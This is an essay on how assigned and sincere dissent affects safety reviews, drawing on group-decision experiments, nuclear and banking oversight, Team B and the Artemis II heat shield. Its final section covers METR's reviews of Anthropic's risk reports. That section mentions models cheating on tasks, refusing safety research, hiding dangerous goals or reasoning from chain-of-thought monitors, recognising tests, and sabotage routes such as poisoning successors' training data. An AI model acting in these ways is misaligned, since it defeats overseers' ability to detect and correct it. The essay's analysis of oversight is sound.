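An assigned critic may still be useful in a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment in group decision making*, studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. People in this position often keep putting money into a losing choice. This tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One possible reason is that the formal role gives a hesitant dissenter permission to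 speak, but the experiment did not test this.

The result is relevant to safety reviews because a company that has spent years developing a pump is under similar pressure to continue. If everyone on the panel already wants to approve the pump, appointing one of them as devil's advocate may not reduce that pressure.

### When each member knows only part of the answer

Sometimes a group has all the facts it needs but no single member does. Suppose a software engineer knows that the pump recalculates any dose in progress at midnight, a nurse knows that many wearers take a slow dose overnight, and a tester knows that nobody ran a test after six in the evening. Each fact sounds harmless alone, but together they point to the midnight fault.

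In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested how real disagreement affects the quality of a decision. Students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts about each candidate, which gave the best candidate three good points and three bad, and each of the others four good and two bad. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

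The students memorised their facts alone for 25 minutes, then wrote down which candidate they preferred. The experimenters used these answers to form groups of three. They told each group that its members held different information, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that the members had to agree on a choice.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
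| --- | --- |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while those that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, nobody mentioned any facts. Its members found that they all preferred the same candidate and chose that one.

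The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak, however. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, and would not have been if one more of the 28 united groups had chosen correctly. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Having somebody on the right side gave a larger and more certain advantage of 36 points, although the experimenters could not assign students to those groups entirely at random.

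One dissenter seems to help a group as much as disagreement among all its members. Three-person groups solved the problem 44% of the time when one member opposed the other two, and 43% of the time when all three disagreed.

An earlier experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, had found no benefit from disagreement. They gave some groups information meant to divide their members between two wrong options, and only 12% of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of the groups whose information pointed to a single wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say this way of creating disagreement did not work well. They formed their own groups based on members' actual preferences, which is a better test.

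Role-played dissent can also help with hidden profiles. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a murder mystery in which each member had a clue that the others lacked. Roberto (2012) reports that groups with a devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. This is the strongest evidence against dismissing assigned critics altogether. But the advocate's job was to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently, whereas person B in Nemeth's experiment argued for the opposite conclusion. A question such as "did anyone test the pump at night?" can bring out the tester's information even if the person asking thinks that the pump is safe.

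### Would a safety panel behave the same way?

The tasks in these experiments were running shops, hiring pilots, awarding compensation and solving a murder. None involved attacking a safety case. Fjermestad's review covers strategic decisions, so it would not have included any experiment on safety arguments.

The experimenters measured whether a group chose the best option or wrote a good plan. They did not measure how often a panel finds a fatal flaw in a safety case, which is what a regulator most wants to know. To measure that, researchers would have to plant a fatal flaw in a safety case, give the same case to several panels of each type, and count how many found the flaw.

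Experts might do better than students because they can check an objection instead of judging the person who makes it. But experts also have settled opinions and professional reputations, and it is harder to change your mind about a pump you have worked on for five years than about an imaginary pilot. The studies with managers suggest that conflict keeps its advantage over consensus among people with some real-world experience. They provide less evidence about people who must publicly admit an error in their own field.

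Safety cases are also far longer than the material used in laboratory experiments. Each student in the pilot experiment had to remember 24 facts, whereas the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has 506 nodes. On a project of that size there is much more information that only one person knows, so a disagreement that makes people talk for longer could be more useful than in the laboratory, or less useful if the dissenter disagrees about the wrong part.

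The largest difference between the students and a manufacturer's panel is in what they want. The students had no reason to prefer one candidate, and if they chose correctly they entered a raffle for music vouchers. The experimenters also told them that there was a right answer. A manufacturer's panel knows which answer its employer would like, and nobody can tell it whether the safety case contains a flaw.

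Intelligence analysts are a closer comparison. In *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, Hastie (2011) describes teams that, like safety panels, are tempted to tell their customers what they want to hear, deal with unlikely events that could kill thousands, and rarely learn whether they were right. Hastie concludes that existing differences of opinion improve most problem-solving groups, but he relies largely on the same laboratory psychology, including the pilot experiment, so his agreement is not independent evidence from the field. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, notes that there is less research on dissent inside organisations and little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions.

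Real disagreement therefore seems likely to help a safety panel, usually more than an assigned critic would. The percentages from the pilot experiment should not be used to predict how many flaws a panel will find.

### Choosing and preparing the critics

In the pilot experiment, every group whose members all had all the facts succeeded, compared with 62% of the groups that relied on a dissenter with the right answer. A panel should therefore give its members the evidence, including test logs and hazard analyses as well as the finished safety case, before anyone starts to argue. If there is too much for everyone to read, members can divide it up, as long as each knows what the others have read.

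Members should also study the evidence alone and write down their verdict before they meet. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recorded their first doubts this way. Otherwise a panel can compare preferences and stop, as the group described earlier did, and a member who has doubts may not mention them after hearing that colleagues are satisfied.

The written verdicts show who holds a doubt, and those people should lead the challenge. Given the results of Nemeth's second experiment, the chair would be unwise to announce them as devil's advocates, even though their doubts are sincere. The chair would do better to introduce a doctor as someone who thinks maxDose is too high for small children and will explain why.

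A panel should be careful about choosing people who object to everything, because their objections are nearly as uninformative as a role-player's. Hastie cites a theoretical result that teammates inclined to agree with you are often the more reliable source of opposing information. For example, when an engineer who has approved 20 pumps refuses to approve the next one, the manufacturer should pay attention. But people who rarely object may miss flaws that a more suspicious colleague would catch, so a panel probably needs both kinds.

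If nobody on the panel has doubts, the chair can look for an outsider who does or ask a member to build a thorough opposing case. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth praises an investment firm that, after deciding which shares to buy, requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo's author spends several days on it and then has to answer questions. Nemeth regards this as a close imitation of sincere dissent, because somebody who works seriously on the opposing case may start to believe parts of it. This is plausible, but it is her opinion rather than an experimental result.

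The two sides can also exchange plans. Simko had subgroups write separate plans and then argue for each other's, and tested this with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. It worked about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both worked better than consensus, but the groups that exchanged plans felt significantly less conflict. For the pump, the manufacturer's engineers would have to argue for restricting it to adults, and the critics would have to argue that it is safe for everyone. Neither side would be arguing sincerely, so the exchange should come after the real doubters have spoken.

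## Who challenges inside safety-critical organisations

In a laboratory, the experimenters decide who will object, and the group breaks up an hour later. A company that wants permanent challengers has to hire them, pay them and go on working with them after they have delayed a product. If the manufacturer of the insulin pump sets up such a team, it has five things to decide:

- Who appoints and pays the challengers?
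- What may they see?
- When do they start: at the first design sketch, or a week before the product goes on sale?
- Can they stop a decision, or only advise against it?
- If managers overrule them, to whom can they appeal?

These decisions depend on one another. For example, a veto won't help the team much if the team sees only the finished safety case.

### Challengers on UK nuclear sites

*Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines challenge as questioning a decision that could affect nuclear safety and requiring an explanation or justification for it. This is the "why?" move of a dialogue game, and it leaves the burden of proof with the operator.

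ONR wants sites to keep challengers apart from advisers. An adviser may have a stake in the project and helps its managers reach a good decision, much as a cooperative reviewer does. A challenger should have no vested interest in the activity, no line responsibility for it and no part in having developed it. Challengers may hold other jobs, but when they challenge they should report to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the project. On a site that follows the guidance, several groups examine safety cases and the decisions based on them:

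| Group | Position | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety advisers | Often work within the project | Advise its managers |
| Peer reviewers, whom some sites call independent nuclear safety assessors | Do not assess their own work | Examine new safety cases and changes to old ones |
| Independent oversight team | Reports to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that director, has access to the board | Inspects anything relevant to safety, sometimes unannounced; writes letters of concern; advises managers to halt work |
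| Nuclear safety committee | At least one member independent of the operator must attend each meeting | Advises on the safety questions the operator refers to it |

Only the oversight team comes close to having a veto. It can advise managers to halt work at any time, but they may refuse. ONR expects the team's agreement to be required before a new plant starts up or an old one returns to service. These are hold points, stages that a project cannot pass without formal release. ONR insists that line managers keep the primary responsibility for safety, which may be why it does not expect the team to have a general veto. Refusing is also relatively easy at a hold point, since the plant is not yet running.

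If managers reject a letter of concern, ONR expects them to record why. A written record lets the board or an inspector check the reasons, but it doesn't ensure that they are good. On the evening before the Challenger launch, for example, Thiokol's managers faxed NASA a page of reasons for flying.

The committee has firmer legal backing than most of these arrangements because the site licence requires it. An operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR and explain why, so the regulator can learn of its objections.

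The operator pays nearly everyone in the table. A director tired of letters of concern might therefore try to cut the oversight team. The licence offers some protection because it requires the operator to control any organisational change that could affect safety. ONR applies this requirement to the people who provide challenge.

These arrangements are still less adversarial than Defence Standard 00-56, which asked for an attempt to refute the safety case. ONR wants people to give and receive challenge in "a positive and constructive manner". Its inspectors look at reporting lines, staffing and whether managers complete the actions they agreed to, but these checks don't measure how many flaws the challengers find. An oversight team could satisfy the guidance without ever trying to refute a safety case.

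The regulator has also struggled to accept challenge. ONR's *Culture assessment report 2023* (2023) warns that the regulator's drive to protect its reputation can leave it risk averse and "closed to challenge and learning".

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a bad model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

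SR 11-7 stated that people who challenge a bank's models need incentives to do so, the competence to understand the models, and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they work separately from the models' developers and when the bank's pay practices and culture support criticism. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing among colleagues and the support of senior managers.

A weakness in finding flaws, reporting them or persuading managers to act reduces the effect of the other two. Suppose a team finds 80% of fatal flaws, reports 80% of those, and persuades managers to act on 80% of its reports. It will stop only 51% of fatal flaws (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Hiring better mathematicians only increases the share of flaws found, and a bank where staff are afraid to report what they find would gain more from increasing the share reported.

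On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and on models used against money laundering.

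The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves. Under this guidance, a bank could have detailed procedures for challenging a credit score but no procedures for challenging an AI agent.

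### Team B

Outsiders can be independent of an organisation without being impartial. In 1976 the CIA let outsiders challenge its National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, an annual report to the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members thought the estimates understated Soviet progress, had proposed a competing analysis in August 1975. William Colby, the director who had considered appointing devil's advocates, put it off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

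The outsiders became known as Team B, but they formed three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. Board members helped to choose all three. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives. Several generals and Paul Wolfowitz, a future deputy secretary of defence, attended its first meeting, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

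Pipes's team concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to surpass the United States and was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It thought CIA analysts had missed this because they assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

Most of the team's specific criticisms proved wrong. Garthoff concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of them did, although he had worked on CIA estimates himself and was not a neutral judge. For example, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, the team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it had.

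The team's reasoning was sometimes worse than its forecasts. In its report, released as the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the team noted that nobody had found a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. No evidence can count against a threat if finding the system and failing to find it are both taken as confirmation.

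*From the Archives* (2025), published by the American defence think tank NIPP, defends the team and argues that faults such as studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation still affect American assessments of adversaries.

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, examined how the exercise had worked two years earlier, without judging who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. The intelligence agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate eminent and articulate outsiders, and somebody had leaked details to the press. The two technical teams did much better. They had a real exchange of views with the analysts, and the committee judged their contribution constructive.

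Membership and the type of question may each explain part of this difference. Analysts can test many claims about a weapon's performance against data, but Soviet leaders' intentions were much harder to check. A one-sided panel is therefore less dangerous on a technical question, where its opponents can show when it is wrong.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with them. The experiments on sincere and role-played dissent give him some support. But the board already believed that the estimates were too low, and it helped pick people who shared that view. This made their objection about as predictable as a devil's advocate's, so only their arguments could count as evidence. Someone without a stake in the answer needed to judge those arguments.

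Senator Malcolm Wallop made a different complaint, that nobody can judge the quality of two competing estimates without asking which is accurate. He was right that good procedure does not guarantee a good estimate. But in 1978 people could already see the faults in procedure and could not yet be sure which estimate was accurate. The committee recommended that outside critiques continue, but from groups with a broad range of views.

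### The Artemis II heat-shield meeting

In January 2026, NASA invited critics to discuss a decision it had already made. Its Orion capsule had returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly. After a long investigation, NASA concluded that the Avcoat had not been permeable enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it.

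The capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, already had a nearly identical shield. NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to avoid the conditions that had caused the cracking. Wattles, in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, reports a difficulty for this argument. The permeable part of the Artemis I shield, about 6% of it, did not crack, but none of the Artemis II shield was permeable.

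On January 8, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a three-hour meeting at the agency's headquarters, with the stated aim of hearing dissenting opinions. Two former astronauts with doubts attended:

- **Danny Olivas** had served on the independent team that NASA appointed to review the damage.
- **Charles Camarda**, who had spent two decades as a NASA researcher, had campaigned in public against flying a crew with this shield.

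Engineers from the Johnson Space Center in Houston presented their analysis. NASA invited two journalists but turned down a request from CNN, where Wattles works.

Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, gives an angry account of the meeting. He had had one day to read hundreds of pages of technical documents. He writes that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, that Camarda could not present his case, and that neither the independent review team nor NASA's engineering and safety centre presented findings. This is one participant's version, but Isaacman himself said the meeting "only reaffirmed" his confidence in NASA's engineers, which does not suggest that much was still open.

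In one day, Camarda found material that he thought damaged NASA's argument. The review team's report contained a picture of a 2019 laboratory test in which Avcoat cracked and shed pieces, three years before Artemis I flew. A chart in another report showed that 40–45% of the medium and large chunks lost on Artemis I came off during the first period of heating. NASA blamed the losses on the time the capsule spent skipping through the upper atmosphere, but changing the skip would not obviously prevent losses that came before it.

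Olivas changed his mind at the meeting, but Camarda did not. They disagreed mainly about the Crack Indication Tool, a program the Houston engineers used to predict when Avcoat would start to crack. Camarda objected that the danger comes from how cracks *grow*, which the tool can't predict. Olivas accepted this limitation but still trusted the tool, because its predictions matched laboratory tests and it reproduced the conditions that had led to the cracking on Artemis I.

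Neither reason is conclusive. Reproducing known damage is easier than predicting damage, and Camarda writes that the laboratory samples were four to six inches across, while the shield is 16.5 feet wide. But Olivas didn't simply give in to pressure, as Camarda suspects an unnamed member of the review team did. Olivas knew far more about the investigation than anyone could learn from a day's reading, and he could name the evidence that had persuaded him.

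### What a safe flight proves

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and its crew splashed down safely on April 10. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that Orion's heat shield had lost much less material than on Artemis I, and in smaller pieces. In October, after further analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reports nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

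The crew's safe return is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Camarda had told CNN before the landing that he expected them to come home. If someone thought the risk of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, a safe flight should raise their belief in the lower risk from 50% to only about 51%. This is because a safe flight has a 95% chance of happening at the higher risk and a 99.9% chance at the lower one.

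The space shuttle had a long run of such successes, completing 24 flights before Challenger without losing anyone. In the early 1980s NASA put the risk of a fatal failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but the shuttle went on to lose two crews in 135 flights, or one in 67.5. At that rate, it had about a 70% chance of completing those first 24 flights safely, so its apparently good record would not have surprised anyone who knew the true risk.

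The condition of the Artemis II shield is much better evidence. Camarda had written that changing the capsule's path would do little to stop the shield from shedding pieces, but the number of damaged areas fell from 103 to nine, which counts heavily against his prediction. The drop also supports NASA's explanation of what went wrong in 2022, though one flight of one shield can't rule out other explanations. Camarda's objection about crack growth is less affected, because the shield had so little damage that engineers had few chances to learn how a large crack would behave.

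The flight's outcome also doesn't change what NASA knew in January. A safety case has to justify a decision on the evidence available at the time. A bad argument may well have a true conclusion, as with the insulin pump's 400 tests. Camarda's main worry was that a safe landing would convince NASA's leaders that they make decisions well. Olivas, who supported the flight, shared the general concern, saying that people who get lucky sometimes convince themselves they are better than they are.

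### The price of objecting

A challenger who is right about a risk will usually appear to have been wrong. If a product has a 1 in 20 chance of failing disastrously, it will work 19 times out of 20, and colleagues will remember that the challenger wanted to delay it.

Camarda says that NASA pushed him out as head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center after he raised safety concerns following the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. His former boss did not respond to CNN. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield expert with more than 30 years at NASA, also opposed flying the crew, but Camarda writes that he would not say so on television until he retired at the end of 2025. Both stories come from Camarda, and two cases are too few to tell how common this is. But if Rasky did stay silent in public to protect his job, one of NASA's best-informed critics was missing from the public debate until three months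 before the launch.

Objections are also easier to act on early. In 2015 NASA chose a shield made of blocks, mainly because blocks were easier to produce than the honeycomb structure used on Apollo. Camarda writes that engineers in Houston filed a formal dissent and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. The leaders may have been right, since NASA says the honeycomb version had cracked at its seams during manufacture and was probably unusable for a return from the Moon. But in 2015 the design could still be changed on paper. By the time Artemis I flew, the next capsule already had a shield that was hard to remove.

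Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis Program Hits Another Delay* reports that NASA postponed Artemis II from September 2025 to April 2026, and that unexpected heat shield erosion contributed to the programme's delays. According to Scientific American, Camarda wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first, which would have required an additional flight. Whether that flight would have been justified depends on how large the risk was, and the two sides disagreed about that.

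The Houston engineers could object to the blocks about seven years before Artemis I flew, but they depended on the programme they were criticising. Outsiders such as Camarda in 2026 could speak freely but had much less time and information. An organisation can learn of more flaws by connecting the two groups. Suppose, to use invented figures, that insiders find 60% of fatal flaws but dare to report only half of these, while outsiders independently find 25% and report them all. Management then learns of about 48% of fatal flaws if the groups work separately, and 70% if insiders can pass everything they find to the outsiders in confidence.

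Such a channel works only if insiders trust it and the outsiders know enough to understand what they hear. It also doesn't stop managers from ignoring a flaw they hear about, which is why ONR's written replies and hold points matter. For the pump, the manufacturer might ask a hospital to nominate two specialists for a fixed term, so that the project's managers could neither choose nor dismiss them. The specialists would see the test logs from the first design review onwards, and any engineer could write to them without telling a manager. Sales would not start until the specialists had agreed or the board had explained in writing, with a copy to the regulator, why it was going ahead without their agreement.

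## Outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, criticise its written arguments about how dangerous its models are. METR reads documents that the public can't see, questions Anthropic's staff and publishes a review. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's Gemini case worked only from published papers. METR has much better access, but Anthropic decides what METR may see and has some control over what METR may publish.

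Anthropic calls these arguments risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they chose the name because they were estimating a level of risk, not arguing that it fell below a limit set in advance. Their top claim was that Claude Opus 4 carried a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They supported this with three general claims about Opus 4:

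1. It is unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing such tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

They then examined nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

No decision depended on this first report. Anthropic (2025) had already judged that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its safety policy would require such an argument. It asked for reviews to try out a possible accountability process.

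### How METR graded the pilot

METR received a draft on August 20, 2025, and published its verdict in October. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), each major claim gets three ratings:

- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic suitably unsure of it?
- **Adequacy of information:** is the evidence clear, or could Anthropic easily have supplied more?
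- **Agreement:** does METR think that evidence, from the report or from elsewhere, strongly supports the claim?

Separate ratings let a reviewer accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it. METR also graded every objection as a minor, significant or critical issue. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion.

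METR found no critical issues. It agreed with the top claim and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes, and mostly agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad motives would have to plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that somebody would probably notice the planning there. METR answered that a model might act on a simple motive, or recognise a test, without writing anything down.

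This is an undercutting defeater. The transcripts may be accurate, but a model could produce clean ones whether or not it had dangerous goals. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because its abilities were so limited.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these were new, so Anthropic dealt with more of the earlier issues than the drop in numbers suggests.

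### A wrong answer about training

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the chain of thought might look more innocent than it should. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought may teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4 had been under a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount may not have been negligible. The first answer was apparently due to miscommunication within the company. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with the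 problem in Opus 4 and two other models.

The correction weakened the claim METR already doubted most and raised the question of whether Anthropic's other answers were right. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers.

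A single interview is a weak check. If one employee in five knows enough to spot a particular false answer, one interview has a 20% chance of exposing it, while ten have an 89% chance.

METR said it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. The pilot caught an error that Anthropic was willing to look for, which is little evidence that a review would catch errors a company wants to hide.

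### The reviewers inside Anthropic

Anthropic also asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team for a critique, which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote. Sam Bowman describes the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team had all the information the report's authors had, whereas METR had to work out what to ask for. The team also checked the facts and did its own analysis of many results.

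By Bowman's account, both the internal team and METR accepted that the risk was very low, though the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of the threats, though they did not accept every criticism. Anthropic also changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

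Agreement between two reviews should reassure a reader less if one reviewer has read the other's work. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. The reviewers of DeepMind's case each wrote down their doubts before comparing them, and METR could have written down its own before opening the internal draft.

The internal team had more access, but METR's question led to the correction about training. Outsiders have to ask about things that insiders may assume someone has already checked. One example can't show that outsiders are generally better at catching such errors, and METR needed Anthropic's staff to find the answer.

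### Two reviews of one report

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a draft sabotage report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by March 3. On March 12, METR (2026) published a review of the original and another of the revised version, with a list of the objections it had dropped.

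This is good practice because someone who reads only the revised report sees fewer flaws and can't tell how many the authors had missed. It also follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to keep a record of doubts even after closing them.

The original review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists eight significant and 15 minor issues with the report. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. Anthropic could fix most of these by rewriting. For example, METR had complained that the report did not say clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Most of the remaining significant issues needed new experiments or analysis, which are hard to complete in three weeks.

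Two broad objections remained. METR thought that Anthropic's tests for bad goals might be unreliable because models can recognise artificial scenarios (evaluation awareness). It rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from the tests. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

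METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Four of these five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

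Readers cannot check how some objections were resolved. When private information from Anthropic satisfied METR, METR withdrew the objection and marked it as "resolved by private correspondence". One such objection concerned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause to METR but did not put the explanation in its report, so readers have to trust METR that it was a good one.

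The answers Anthropic gave METR privately did not always help its case. Anthropic said that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had problems nobody had caught.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability emerging. Those weeks are fairly good evidence about what the model can do, since so many people were trying it. But they are weak evidence that it would never attempt rare, well-hidden sabotage, much as one safe landing gave NASA little evidence about the risk of losing a crew.

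### Agreeing with an unsupported conclusion

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a harsher review of a different argument. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was the same survey of 16 people. This time METR had obtained the questions, and it describes several faults in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

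- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have given the reassuring answer.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger threshold in or out, and its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied a higher risk.
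- One of those five never directly answered the follow-up question. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short of the threshold.

Anthropic had also reviewed this report internally, but the miscount remained when METR examined it. Anthropic mentioned the missing answer to METR in correspondence, and METR expected the company to correct the text.

METR also objected to the inference from the survey. Even if AI can't fully automate AI research, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could still speed up progress dangerously. Anthropic also hadn't argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

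METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

This is honest, but strange for a challenger to do. Suppose an assessor decides that 400 tests of an insulin pump are too few, runs several thousand more, and finds that the pump is safe. Patients are no worse off, but the manufacturer's safety case is still bad, and the assessor has done the manufacturer's work. In a dialogue game, the proposer would have to produce the missing reasons or withdraw the claim.

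METR's grading scale makes this easy to overlook. Across three rounds of review, it found the following:

| Anthropic's argument | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (2025) | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

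The last row accounts for revisions that Anthropic had not yet published. METR recorded no critical issues in any of these reviews, even for an argument that it considered inadequate. An issue counts as critical only if it makes METR doubt the conclusion, and METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would probably have called some of the survey's faults critical. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its reviewers had found nothing critical in an inadequate argument. METR could prevent this by first grading the argument only on the evidence it presents, and then stating separately what else METR knows.

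### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026 and was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted to reflect its uncertainty. The company also had Claude review a draft of the report.

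In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the misalignment argument. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

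They were much less impressed by the argument, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think, whereas in March private information had mostly led METR to drop or soften objections.

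METR had also given limited ability as one of its reasons for accepting the pilot's conclusion a year earlier. The argument was reasonable both times, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. When it fails, someone will have to show that the safeguards or the alignment training work. Jurkovic and colleagues did not rely on either in their review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, examined a different part of the report more thoroughly. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

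That disagreement may be more useful than another verdict on overall risk. A company sets an early-warning threshold to give itself time to prepare, and it loses that time if it doesn't notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

### More access, less to publish

In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators say that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they published a table showing which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

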